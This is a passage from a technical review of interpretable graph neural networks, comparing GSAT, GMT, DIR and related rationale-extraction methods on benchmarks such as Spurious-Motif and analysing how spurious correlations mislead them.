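This is good evidence that GSAT's predictions depend less on its particular scores, but weaker evidence that its explanations are worse. GSAT's explanation AUC on the same two datasets was already about 99%, which left almost no room for improvement. Counterfactual fidelity also depends on how far apart the scores are. If they all lie close to $r$, the random replacements do too, and the prediction hardly changes. Bunched scores could therefore lower counterfactual fidelity even if the classifier averaged correctly. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the sampling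 method's own fidelity rose and then fell as its scores collapsed towards $r$.

### Graph Multilinear Net

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, Graph Multilinear Net (GMT), has a sampling version called GMT-sam, which trains in two stages.

In the first stage, the extractor scores the edges and GMT-sam samples subgraphs from those scores, up to 200 in the experiments. The classifier predicts a label from each subgraph, and the average of these predictions goes into the loss, along with GSAT's penalty. Each subgraph either keeps an edge (1) or drops it (0). This choice has no useful gradient, so GMT-sam uses the 0 or 1 to compute the prediction but passes gradients back as if it had used the score. With 100 independent subgraphs, the standard error of the average predicted probability is at most 0.05, however many edges the graph has.

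A drawback of more sampling is that averaging over many subgraphs makes it easier for all the scores to settle at $r$ early in training, when they are nearly random. Chen and colleagues therefore use a warm-up where necessary, in which they draw one subgraph at a time, start $r$ at 1 and make the penalty larger. The extra randomness of single draws helps keep the scores of important and unimportant edges apart.

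In the second stage, GMT-sam freezes the extractor and trains a new classifier on its scores, so that a prediction needs one run instead of up to 200. The new classifier again receives a soft subgraph, usually with the lowest scores set to zero. The finished model therefore still uses the soft subgraph as a shortcut, although the extractor learned without it.

Removing low-scoring edges matters a great deal for accuracy. On the Spurious-Motif graphs of Wu and colleagues with a bias of 50%, the first-stage classifier was 47% accurate, about the same as GSAT's. A new classifier with ordinary soft weights reached 48%, and one that did not receive the lowest-scoring edges reached 60%. Averaging over subgraphs therefore improved the extractor, whose explanation AUC was 85.5% against 74.5% for GSAT, but classification accuracy rose substantially only after the low-scoring edges were removed.

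### The linear variant

GMT-lin avoids sampling. It applies the scores only in the first layer of message passing, and later layers use every edge at full weight. Each walk therefore contains at most one score, so the network is linear in the scores if its other functions are linear. Chen and colleagues also tried applying the scores in the last layer, or in each layer in turn with the outputs averaged, but the first layer worked best.

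For the walk out and back along one edge, GMT-lin gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the correct average. For the walk over two different edges, it also gives 0.5, but the correct average is 0.25, which the ordinary soft subgraph gives. On the diol, GMT-lin's total of 7.9 is further from the true 6.65 than the soft subgraph's 6.32.

GMT-lin exactly computes the average for another kind of classifier, one that receives the sampled subgraph in its first layer and the whole graph after that. This makes the prediction less interpretable, because edges outside the rationale still carry messages in the later layers and the prediction no longer comes from the rationale alone.

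### Results on twelve benchmarks

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 12 benchmarks, ten of which have known true rationales. The table shows average explanation AUC (in %) over ten seeds for seven of those ten, leaving out the three Spurious-Motif datasets. Experiments on the first three datasets in the table use GIN, with GSAT as the baseline. The last four datasets contain points in space, such as particle tracks or the amino acids of a protein, and their baseline is LRI, the successor to GSAT.

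| Dataset | Baseline | GMT-lin | GMT-sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs (house or cycle) | 98.9 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| Mutag (mutagenic molecules) | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| MNIST-75sp (handwritten digits) | 80.5 | 83.0 | 86.5 |
| ActsTrack (particle tracks) | 74.4 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Tau3Mu (particle decays) | 78.2 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| SynMol (functional groups) | 89.2 | 96.2 | 93.9 |
| PLBind (protein binding sites) | 54.9 | 59.7 | 60.0 |

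GMT-sam beats the baseline on all seven datasets, though by only 0.1 points on Tau3Mu. GMT-lin beats the baseline on six, and it beats GMT-sam on three of the four spatial datasets even though it is the cruder approximation. This suggests that performance depends on more than how accurately a method approximates the average.

The gains in prediction were mostly modest. On ogbg-molhiv, GMT-sam reached a prediction AUC of 77.2%, against 76.1% for GSAT. On ActsTrack, it reached 98.6%, against 94.0% for LRI. GMT-lin's score on Tau3Mu was nearly four points lower than LRI's.

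Chen and colleagues also tuned GMT more than the methods they compared it with. They ran GSAT and LRI with the recommended settings, but for GMT they searched over $r$, the penalty's weight, the number of samples, the warm-up and nine ways of preparing the scores for the new classifier. They chose among these using validation accuracy, not the true rationales, but a wider search can still improve GMT's results.

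A baseline's score can also vary between papers. At the heaviest bias on Spurious-Motif, GMT-sam had an explanation AUC of 73.5% and GSAT had 65.3%, but GSAT reached 72.0% in a rerun reported in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*.

Sampling made training slower. With 100 subgraphs per step, an epoch on BA-2Motifs with GIN took 6.3 seconds instead of 0.7. Prediction took about as long as with GSAT because the second stage removed the need for sampling.

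Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on classifying single nodes, where no true rationales were available. On a network of physics co-authors, GMT-lin's counterfactual fidelity was almost twice GSAT's (16.4 against 8.7), but its sufficiency, which measures whether the selected part alone is enough for the prediction, was lower (70.4 against 85.9). Although both of GMT-lin's figures varied widely between runs, they suggest that a model can become more sensitive to its scores without selecting a better explanation.

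### GMT-lin on BA-HouseGrid and Benzene

Xin and colleagues reran GSAT and GMT-lin in 2025 with a two-layer GIN, recommended settings and five seeds. Their tests included two datasets that Chen and colleagues had not used. BA-HouseGrid consists of artificial graphs with a house or a 3 × 3 grid as the motif. Benzene has 12,000 molecules, labeled by whether they contain a benzene ring, a ring of six carbon atoms.

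| Dataset | GSAT, explanation AUC (%) | GMT-lin, explanation AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-HouseGrid | 98.55 ± 0.59 | 85.68 ± 2.79 |
| Benzene | 91.57 ± 1.48 | 83.90 ± 6.07 |

The 13-point difference on BA-HouseGrid is far larger than the variation between seeds. The difference on Benzene is less certain, because GMT-lin's results varied by six points. GSAT's score on Benzene looks reliable, since Tai and colleagues later obtained 90.66%. GMT-lin had no recommended settings for either dataset, so tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

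The ranking of methods also depends on the backbone. With CIN++, a network that also passes messages through cycles, Xin and colleagues report 93.68% for GMT-lin and 91.04% for GSAT on BA-HouseGrid, and 94.44% for GMT-lin and 95.40% for GSAT on Benzene. The GSAT figure for BA-HouseGrid needs checking. Its mean and standard deviation, 91.04 ± 6.59, match those Chen and colleagues list for the method of Yu and colleagues on Mutag exactly, so it may be a copying error.

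The reruns do not refute the case for averaging over subgraphs, because Xin and colleagues did not test GMT-sam, and GMT-lin averages correctly only for its unusual kind of classifier. But they show that making a network more linear in its scores can make its explanations much worse. One possible reason is that GMT-lin's later layers still pass messages along an edge that the first layer has weakened. Losing a motif edge in the first layer then harms the prediction less, so the classification loss pushes that edge's score above $r$ less strongly. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

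GMT-sam remains the better evidence for the approach, but it changes two things at once. It averages over many subgraphs, and it trains the classifier on whole edges instead of fractional ones. Chen and colleagues found that explanations on Spurious-Motif improved with more samples before levelling off, which suggests that averaging helps on its own.

An exact average would estimate more accurately how well a set of edge scores predicts the label, but when several sets predict it equally well, it would not steer training toward the one that matches the true rationale. On Benzene, for example, GSAT and GMT-lin both classified every test molecule correctly with GIN, yet the quality of their explanations differed by almost eight points.

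## How spurious correlations lead to the wrong subgraph

Spurious correlations make other subgraphs predict the label about as well as the true rationale, so training does little to favor the true one. Wu and colleagues used a causal model, which specifies which quantities in the data influence which others, to describe how this happens.

### A causal model of graphs and labels

In the model, a graph $G$ consists of a causal part $C$, which determines the label $Y$, and a non-causal part $S$, which is everything else. $C$ is therefore the true rationale. In the artificial graphs from the first section, $C$ is the motif and $S$ is the base.

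If $C$ and $S$ occur independently, $S$ is useless for predicting the label. A spurious correlation needs a link between them, which can arise in three ways. The motif can influence the base. For example, a dataset's builder might pick a motif first, then attach its usual base with 60% probability and each of the other two bases with 20% probability. The base can also influence the motif, if the builder picks the base first and uses the same percentages. Or a third factor can influence both. In the example by Wu and colleagues, this factor is a hidden number between 0 and 1, and a high value makes both wheels and cycles more common, so the two tend to appear together. In chemistry, it could be a laboratory that works mostly with one carbon skeleton and one functional group.

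The first two cases can produce identical data, but swapping the base affects them differently. If the base influences the motif, the swap can also change the motif and therefore the label. Wu and colleagues leave this case out of their main proofs.

The model also requires that

$$Y \perp S \mid C$$

This means that the label $Y$ is independent of the base $S$ given the motif $C$. Among graphs with a house, the label is the same whether the base is a tree, a ladder or a wheel. But among graphs with a tree, the label still varies with the motif. Biased data can therefore still distinguish the motif from the base, as long as some graphs break the usual pairing. If every house came with a tree and every other motif with its own base, the label would also be independent of the motif given the base, and more data of the same kind would not help tell the two apart.

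The whole graph also passes, because nothing is left outside it that could add information. Wu and colleagues therefore prefer the smallest subgraph that passes. Finding it can take exponential time, so they fix the size of the rationale in their experiments.

The model assumes that a graph can be cut cleanly into $C$ and $S$. Wu and colleagues give a counterexample in which several houses form a ring. The houses determine the label and the ring shape is the spurious pattern, so breaking up the ring can damage the houses. They also assume that the base contains no copy of the motif. Their own benchmark may violate this assumption, because a large wheel base contains many smaller cycles, and the cycle is one of the motifs.

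### Why training error ignores the condition

Ordinary training adjusts the extractor $e$ and the classifier $g$ to minimise the average loss:

$$\min_{e,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(g(e(G)),Y\big)\big]$$

The rationale affects this loss only through the prediction. A rationale made of the motif and the base can lead to the same predictions as the motif alone, in which case the loss does not penalise including the base. A rationale that contains only the base leads to mistakes on graphs that break the correlation. Perfect optimisation on unlimited data would reject it, but a real network learns in small steps from limited data and may learn the base first. The stronger the correlation, the less the network can then reduce the loss by learning the motif.

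### The Spurious-Motif benchmark

Wu and colleagues built Spurious-Motif to control that strength. It has 18,000 graphs, of which 9,000 are for training, 3,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. The motifs (cycle, house and crane) and the bases (ladder, tree and wheel) are each numbered 0 to 2. The node features are random, so only the structure is informative. In the training set, each motif is equally common, and the base follows the distribution

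$$P(S=s\mid C=c)=\begin{cases} b & \text{if } s=c\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-b}{2} & \text{if } s\neq c\end{cases}$$

With $b=0.9$, about 2,700 of the 3,000 houses have a tree as their base, 150 have a ladder and 150 have a wheel. With $b=1/3$, the data are balanced and the base is unrelated to the label. In the validation and test sets, motifs and bases are always paired at random.

The motif identifies one of three equally common labels, so it carries $\log_2 3\approx1.585$ bits of information about the label. The base carries

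$$I(S;Y)=\log_2 3+b\log_2 b+(1-b)\log_2\frac{1-b}{2}$$

| Bias $b$ | Information from the base (bits) | What the motif adds once the base is known (bits) | Training accuracy using only the base | Test accuracy using only the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.585 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 1.50 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 70% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 90% | 33% |

At $b=0.9$, a network that has learned the base can gain only 0.57 bits from the motif, about a third of what an untrained network could gain from it. That gain also depends on just 900 exceptions among the 9,000 training graphs, which a large network may be able to memorise from accidental details such as their random node features.

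In *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that most methods reached more than 99% accuracy on the training graphs in their version of the benchmark, while test accuracy fell sharply as the bias grew. At $b=0.9$, a network that uses only the base can't exceed 90% training accuracy, so these networks must have used something else to fit the exceptions, but high training accuracy doesn't show whether it was the motif.

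### Why a network may learn the base first

Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, argue that the spurious part of real data is often easier to learn than the causal part, and that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. They illustrate this with random graphs of 50 coloured nodes, each labelled according to which of two motifs it contains. Each training graph also had one extra node, purple for one label and cyan for the other, with a feature value 100 times that of an ordinary colour. On test graphs without the extra node, four standard GNNs averaged between 50.9% and 60.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

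This is an extreme case, because the extra node is very conspicuous and its colour matches the label in every training graph. The graphs and labels alone could not have ruled out the extra node. When Younesian and colleagues also trained the networks with labels marking the relevant nodes, average accuracy rose to 71–74%, although it varied by about 20 points between runs.

In Spurious-Motif, the base has no such amplified feature, but it is much larger than the motif. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) examined representations a GNN had learned without labels and found that they mostly captured the base. In a modified version of the benchmark, the base shrank from about 40 nodes to 12 and the number of motifs grew from one to ten. A classifier using these representations then reached 62.1% on the test graphs, up from 40.3%. Size therefore seems to affect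 which part a network captures, although this is only indirect evidence about networks trained with labels.

### The results of 2022

Wu and colleagues trained ordinary GNNs and GNNs with graph attention on Spurious-Motif. They also applied GNNExplainer, the post-hoc method from the first section, to ordinarily trained networks.

| Measure (%) | Balanced | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
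| Test accuracy, ordinary training | 42.99 | 39.69 | 38.93 | 33.61 |
| Test accuracy, attention | 43.07 | 39.42 | 37.41 | 33.46 |
| Precision at 5, attention | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.2 | 13.4 |
| Precision at 5, GNNExplainer | – | 20.3 | 16.7 | 6.6 |

At $b=0.9$, both kinds of network are about as accurate as one that uses only the base. This doesn't prove that they relied on the base, since random guessing would also score 33%. A second classifier, which Wu and colleagues trained on the complement as part of their own method, shows the danger more clearly. Its predictions had an average entropy of 0.53 nats, against 1.10 for an even guess among three labels, so it was often confident, but it was right on 33.4% of the test graphs.

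The explanations also get worse, but unevenly. Attention's precision hardly changes up to $b=0.7$, where the base already carries 0.40 bits, and then drops by almost five points. GNNExplainer's precision falls steadily. An average test graph has 131 edges, six of them in the house, so picking five edges at random would give a precision of about 5%, and GNNExplainer does little better than that at $b=0.9$. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned the bias, in which case the explanations are faithful even though they miss the motif. But an explainer that works badly on these networks could get the same score.

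### Larger test graphs also lower accuracy

Ordinary training reaches only 43% accuracy even on balanced data, where the base doesn't help predict the label, so spurious correlation can't be the reason. Wu and colleagues deliberately included larger bases in the test set, so test graphs average 88.7 nodes and training graphs only 25.4. Their network classifies a graph by averaging the representations of all its nodes. The five nodes of a house make up about 20% of that average in a typical training graph, but only about 6% in a typical test graph.

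The validation graphs have 26.1 nodes on average, so they don't reveal this problem. They do help against the spurious correlation, because Wu and colleagues used them to decide when to stop training and which model to keep. Someone with only biased data would lack that help and might well end up with a worse model.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues (2022) roughly separate the effect of larger test graphs from that of the spurious correlation. In their version of the benchmark, ordinary training reached 88.7% accuracy when they shuffled the data so that training and test graphs came from the same distribution. Accuracy was about 29 points lower, at 59.5%, with larger test graphs but no spurious correlation, and another 10 points lower, at 49.6%, when they added the spurious correlation ($b=0.9$). When they also made the node features correlate with the label, accuracy at $b=0.9$ fell to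 41.4%.

### GSAT's theorem on spurious patterns

Miao and colleagues argue that limiting information can remove spurious patterns without any causal analysis. Their theorem supposes that every graph $G$ contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ that determines the label in the sense that

$$Y=f(G_S^*)+\epsilon$$

Here $f$ is a "deterministic invertible function" and the randomness $\epsilon$ is independent of $G$. The theorem then states that for any $\beta$ from 0 to 1, choosing $G_S=G_S^*$ maximises

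$$I(G_S;Y)-\beta I(G_S;G)$$

over all subgraphs $G_S$ of $G$. (The subscript marks a selected subgraph and has nothing to do with the non-causal part $S$.)

The proof rewrites this objective as

$$(1-\beta)I(G;Y)-(1-\beta)I(G;Y\mid G_S)-\beta I(G;G_S\mid Y)$$

The first term is the same for every subgraph. The second is zero when $G_S$ contains all the information the graph has about the label. The third is zero when the label is enough to identify the selected subgraph. The motif meets both conditions, but the base alone fails the condition for the second term, and the motif with the base fails the condition for the third.

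On Spurious-Motif with $b=0.9$ and $\beta=0.5$, counting only the types of motif and base, the objective is 0.79 bits for the motif alone, 0.51 for the motif with the base, and 0.22 for the base alone. Without a limit, the training loss does not distinguish the motif alone from the motif with the base.

For the third term, the theorem needs the label and the rationale to determine each other. Spurious-Motif meets this condition, at least for shapes, because each label has exactly one motif, but Miao and colleagues' own solubility example does not, because whether a molecule contains the chlorine atom or the ten-carbon group can't be inferred from the label "insoluble".

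The noise term causes a further problem. The proof recovers the rationale as $f^{-1}(Y-\epsilon)$ and concludes that the third term is zero because $\epsilon$ is independent of $G$. But the rationale can't be calculated this way from $Y$ without knowing $\epsilon$. Suppose two equally common motifs determine a yes-or-no label, and chance then flips 10% of the labels, which fits the formula if addition is modulo 2. The motif carries 0.53 bits about the label and 1 bit about the graph, so its objective is $0.53-\beta$. With $\beta=0.8$ this is $-0.27$, so an empty subgraph, which scores 0, is better. The proof works when there is no noise and $f$ is invertible.

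Even then, the true rationale may not be the only maximum. If the extractor always selects a distinctive fragment of each motif, the fragment and the label determine each other, so the objective has the same value as for the whole motif. For $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1, the theorem rules out the base, either alone or with the motif, but it does not guarantee that the extractor selects the whole motif. At $\beta=0$ the whole graph ties with the motif, and at $\beta=1$ an empty subgraph does.

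### When the spurious part carries more information

The theorem's remaining premise, that the noise is independent of the graph, excludes an important kind of spurious correlation. Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish cases where $C$ directly influences $S$ from cases where the label $Y$ does. In the latter cases, $S$ can contain information about $Y$ that $C$ lacks, so $Y\perp S\mid C$ no longer holds.

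One test of this uses handwritten digits converted to graphs. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but 25% of the labels are then flipped at random. The digit's colour matches the flipped label in about 85% of the training images. A model that uses only the shape can therefore be right 75% of the time, and one that uses only the colour about 85%. The shape carries 0.19 bits of information about the label and the colour 0.39, so a search for the most informative part would choose the colour. In Spurious-Motif, by contrast, the true rationale always carries more information than the spurious part.

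In the test images, the colour matches the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training reached 14.0% accuracy, far below the 50% or so expected from guessing, so the network almost certainly relied on colour. The information-bottleneck method of Yu and colleagues did hardly better, at 15.4%. Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that such methods have a guarantee only when $Y\perp S\mid C$ holds. Colour is also a feature of the nodes, so selecting the right nodes would not necessarily remove it.

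### Why measured explanations can still worsen

Spurious-Motif comes much closer to meeting the theorem's premises, yet GSAT's explanations often get worse as the bias grows. The table shows GSAT's explanation AUC with three backbones. Miao and colleagues measured the first two, and *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* reports the third, LE, the type of GNN that Wu and colleagues used.

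| Backbone | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 |
| PNA | 83.3 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| LE | 77.3 | 75.3 | 72.3 |

The theorem describes the best possible subgraph when all the probabilities are known. GSAT estimates them from 9,000 graphs and minimises a bound on the objective, which treats the base differently. With $r=0.7$, an edge of the base adds no penalty if its score stays at 0.7, and a random 70% of a tree or a wheel is probably still easy to recognise. The classifier can therefore learn the base without incurring a penalty. Once it has, losing a motif edge does less harm, so training pushes that edge's score above $r$ less strongly.

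This account fits the results with GIN. Without the penalty, explanation AUC was about 66% at all three levels of bias. The penalty added 13.8 points at $b=0.5$, 8.2 at $b=0.7$ and 5.7 at $b=0.9$. It also seemed to hurt prediction at $b=0.9$, where accuracy was 44.2% with the penalty and 49.8% without it, although both figures varied by more than five points between runs.

PNA follows this pattern less closely. Its explanations improved as the bias increased, and the penalty added 1.3 points at $b=0.5$ but about 8 at both higher levels. But its test accuracy fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. Explanations can improve while predictions get worse if the extractor ranks the motif's edges highest but the classifier uses the base edges that still get through. Miao and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

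Tuning may also contribute to the decline with GIN. Miao and colleagues chose the settings using the dataset with $b=0.5$ and applied them to all three datasets, so the settings may suit the other two less well.

### Scaffolds in real molecules

The same problem probably occurs in real molecular data. A molecule's scaffold is its rings and the chains that link them, without the side groups. Chemists often make many variants of one scaffold, and if most of them are active, a network can learn to recognise the scaffold and ignore the groups that distinguish active variants from inactive ones. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) warned that graph models can memorise the scaffolds in their training data and then fail on new ones, and recommended that evaluations account for scaffold overlap between training and test data.

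Chen and colleagues (2022) measured such a failure on DrugOOD, a collection of drug-discovery data. Ordinary training reached a prediction AUC of 84.7% when they shuffled the molecules, but only 68.9% when the test molecules had new scaffolds. The method of Yu and colleagues, which selects a subgraph under an information limit, didn't help and reached 62.0%. The drop shows that what the network learned did not carry over to new scaffolds, but it doesn't show which atoms the network used. A scaffold can also affect how a drug binds to its target, so part of it may belong to the true rationale.

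## Testing a rationale by changing the rest of the graph

One way to test a candidate rationale is to change the rest of the graph and check for invariance, meaning that the rationale still predicts the label equally well.

To define it, suppose the data come from several environments, meaning sources or conditions in which the rest of the graph may relate to the label differently. Two laboratories could be two environments. A rationale $C$ is invariant if

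$$P^{e}(Y\mid C)=P^{e'}(Y\mid C)\quad\text{for all environments } e \text{ and } e'$$

In one environment, 90% of the graphs with a tree might have the label "house", and in another only a third. If every graph with a house motif has that label in both environments, the motif passes the test, while the tree fails because its relationship to the label changes.

An empty subgraph also passes the invariance test if label frequencies are the same in every environment, so invariance is useful only together with accurate prediction. *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025) combines the two by maximising the information a representation carries about the label while requiring the representation to be independent of the environment. This requirement is stricter than the equation above. If one laboratory studies more graphs with the house motif than another, the motif depends on the environment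 even though its relation to the label is the same in both.

Most datasets don't record environments at all. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a method, Discovering Invariant Rationales (DIR), that makes its own.

### DIR step by step

The extractor scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring edges, a fixed proportion $r$ of the total, as the rationale $\tilde c$. On Spurious-Motif, $r$ is 0.25, so the rationale contains about nine of the 35 edges in an average training graph. The remaining edges form the complement $\tilde s$. A second GNN encodes the two parts separately.

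DIR stores the complements in a memory bank and pairs each rationale with complements from other graphs. A hundred graphs give 10,000 pairs, and each pair has the label of the graph its rationale came from.

DIR does not build a new graph for each pair. It combines two predictions instead. One classifier computes a score for each label from the rationale, $\hat y_{\tilde c}$, and a separate shortcut classifier does the same from the complement, $\hat y_{\tilde s}$. The joint prediction multiplies them label by label:

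$$\hat y=\hat y_{\tilde c}\odot\sigma(\hat y_{\tilde s})$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the shortcut scores to between 0 and 1. Suppose the rationale is a house, with a score of 2 for "house" and 0 for the other two labels, and the complement is a tree. The shortcut classifier has learned to associate trees with houses, so it gives "house" a score of 2 and the others −2. The joint score for "house" is then $2\times0.88=1.76$, which gives a probability of 74% and a loss of 0.30 nats. If the complement is a wheel instead, the shortcut score for "house" is −2, the joint score falls to 0.24, and the loss rises to 0.95 nats.

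Wu and colleagues explain the purpose with an example in which a rationale is paired with its own graph's complement. A house on a tree, the usual pairing, produces a small loss, so the main classifier learns little from it. A house on a wheel is an exception and produces a large loss, so the network should learn mostly from such graphs. But in training, nearly all the pairs contain another graph's complement, and the size of their loss doesn't depend on whether the original graph was an exception.

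A separate loss trains the shortcut classifier to predict the label from the complement alone. DIR blocks the gradients of this loss from reaching the rest of the network, so the extractor and the encoder aren't trained to improve that prediction.

For each complement, DIR averages the loss over all the rationales paired with it. This average is the risk $\mathcal R(\tilde s)$, and the main objective is

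$$\min\ \mathbb E_{\tilde s}\big[\mathcal R(\tilde s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_{\tilde s}\big[\mathcal R(\tilde s)\big]$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate predictions, and the second penalizes differences in accuracy across complements. $\lambda$ is 0.01 on Spurious-Motif. After training, DIR discards the shortcut classifier and predicts from $\hat y_{\tilde c}$ alone.

### Which term tells the motif from the base

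Suppose one ideal extractor always selects the motif in Spurious-Motif with a bias of $b=0.9$, and another always selects the base, ignoring the size limit. A complement from a random graph carries no information about the label of the graph that supplied the rationale, so the mean risk can't fall below $H(Y\mid\tilde C)$, the uncertainty about the label once the rationale is known, no matter how the joint prediction uses the complement. This bound is zero for the motif and about 0.39 nats for the base. The 0.39 nats equal 0.57 bits, the information about the label that the motif adds once the base is known.

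The variance is zero in both cases. In the example above, when the complement is a tree, the loss is 0.30 for houses and 0.95 for each of the other two motifs, an average of 0.73. With a wheel or a ladder, a different motif has the low loss, but the average is still 0.73 because the three motifs are equally common. The same symmetry holds for the extractor that selects the base.

The two extractors therefore differ in the mean but not in the variance. But ordinary training of an extractor and a classifier has the same minimum, since its classifier also receives only the rationale, so swapping complements adds nothing in this ideal case.

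If label noise is added so that the motif matches the label in 80% of the graphs and the base matches it in 90%, with the errors spread evenly over the other two labels, the motif's lowest possible mean risk rises to 0.64, while the base's stays at 0.39. Both variances are still zero, so DIR should prefer the base whatever the value of $\lambda$.

| What changes from pair to pair | Labels | Lowest mean risk, motif selected | Lowest mean risk, base selected |
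|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the extractor left out | clean | 0 | 0.39 |
| Whatever the extractor left out | noisy | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| The actual base | clean | 0 | 1.10 |
| The actual base | noisy | 0.64 | 1.10 |

The last two rows show the results expected if the actual bases were replaced at random while the motifs and labels stayed the same. A classifier that received only the base could then do no better than guess among three labels, and the mean risk would favour the motif even with noisy labels. Wu and colleagues state their principle for this kind of replacement, but DIR can only replace what the extractor leaves out, so if the extractor has selected the base, DIR swaps the motifs.

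The noisy case lies outside DIR's assumptions, because the base can predict better than the motif only if it follows the noisy label directly, which breaks the condition $Y\perp S\mid C$. The theory also leaves a gap in the clean case. Its proof that the right solution is unique compares two classifiers that both receive the true rationale, so it doesn't cover extractors that fail to find that rationale.

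Wu and colleagues saw the variance term rise early in training and then fall almost to zero, while precision improved quickly during the rise and slowly afterwards. They interpret this as the extractor first finding the rationale and the classifier then adjusting to it. By the calculation above, a model that selects the base can also reach zero variance, so a variance near zero does not show that the rationale is correct.

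### How well DIR did

Wu and colleagues compared DIR with three established methods for learning from several environments. IRM is designed to learn a representation that lets the same classifier work in every environment, V-REx penalises differences in risk between environments, and Group DRO focuses training on the group with the worst results. The table shows test accuracy (in %) on Spurious-Motif.

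| Method | Balanced | $b=0.5$ | $b=0.7$ | $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 41.51 | 39.38 | 39.32 | 33.90 |
| V-REx | 42.83 | 39.43 | 39.08 | 34.81 |
| IRM | 42.26 | 41.30 | 40.16 | 35.12 |
| DIR without the variance term | 45.87 | 43.81 | 42.69 | 37.12 |
| DIR | 47.03 | 45.50 | 43.36 | 39.87 |

DIR performs best at every level of bias, but the comparison puts the other three methods at a disadvantage. They need environments that differ, but Wu and colleagues gave them random groups of training graphs. These groups all have the same bias on average, so the spurious correlation looks as stable as the true one.

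Removing spurious correlations can't fully explain DIR's lead either. DIR is already four points above ordinary training on balanced data, which has no such correlations, and six points above at $b=0.9$. Dropping three quarters of the edges may help DIR on the test graphs, which are much larger. The variance term added 1.6 points on average, but the gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs only at $b=0.9$, where it was 2.75 points.

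DIR's precision at 5 was 25.7% on balanced data and 19.2% at $b=0.9$, so about one of its five highest-scoring edges belonged to the motif. The next-best interpretable method in the comparison reached 14.8% at $b=0.9$.

DIR looks worse when measured by explanation AUC. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* lists its AUC as 78.15% at $b=0.5$, 77.68% at $b=0.7$ and 49.08%, about chance, at $b=0.9$, where the bias is strongest. PGExplainer, which unlike DIR was not designed to withstand bias, has 72.34% at $b=0.9$ in the same table. The AUC figures come from a rerun with GIN as the backbone, so they describe different models from the precision figures. The two measures can also differ for a single model, because precision at 5 covers only the top of the ranking.

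### What the other designs take for granted

*Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (2022) introduced GREA, which swaps complements in a simpler way. It adds the representation of one graph's rationale to that of another graph's complement and trains the classifier to predict the first graph's label from the sum:

$$h_{(i,j)}=h^{\text{rationale}}_i+h^{\text{complement}}_j$$

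A batch of $B$ graphs gives $B-1$ extra examples per graph. GREA also trains the same classifier on the rationale alone. *Learning from shortcut* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes causal attention learning (CAL) as part of the same family. CAL selects both nodes and edges and treats the representations of the complements as environments. Like DIR, these methods assume that the extractor's initial division of the graph is roughly right.

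In *Fine-Grained Graph Rationalization*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) keep that assumption but make the test harder. They argue that adding or multiplying two summaries of whole subgraphs is too crude, so their method, FIG, mixes individual nodes instead. The extractor picks the $K$ highest-scoring nodes as the rationale. An attention layer called the intervener then lets these nodes exchange information with nodes from the complement of the same graph or another one. The intervener learns to increase the loss while the rest of the network learns to reduce it, and the loss includes a penalty on attention between the two parts. The extractor should therefore pick nodes that remain predictive despite the intervener's changes.

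Xu and colleagues report that FIG predicts better than 13 other methods on seven real datasets. Its explanations have a weakness, because the intervener stays in place after training. The rationale's nodes have already exchanged information with the complement when the classifier receives them, so the prediction doesn't come from the rationale alone. In a faster variant, the extractor first blends all the nodes into eight virtual ones and selects some of those as the rationale, so the rationale no longer corresponds to a definite part of the graph.

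CIGA, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, compares graphs instead of swapping their parts. It looks for the parts that have most in common among graphs with the same label. On Spurious-Motif with clean labels and $b=0.9$, two random graphs labelled "house" always share the motif, and they share the base with probability $0.9^2+2\times0.05^2\approx0.82$. CIGA should therefore choose the motif. With the noisy labels from before, two such graphs share the motif with probability only 0.66, and CIGA should choose the base. It assumes that the true rationale varies less within a label than the spurious part does, or $H(C\mid Y)<H(S\mid Y)$. DisC assumes the opposite. It first extracts the part that a network learns most easily, treats it as spurious, and looks for the rationale in what is left.

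SGR, the shortcut-guided method of Yue and colleagues, assumes that a GNN learns mainly shortcuts early in training. It therefore trains an ordinary GNN for only two or three epochs and freezes it. A second round of training minimizes the information that the rationale shares with the frozen network's representation and maximizes the information that the complement shares with it. SGR then swaps complements as GREA does.

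To support the assumption, Yue and colleagues added 1,000 cycles attached to trees to a set of 3,000 balanced graphs. After two epochs, the loss was almost zero on the added graphs but still high on the balanced ones. The network had learned something about the added graphs early, but it may not have relied on the tree alone. About a third of the graphs with a tree were not cycles, so a well-calibrated classifier that used only the tree would have a loss of about 0.4 nats on the added graphs.

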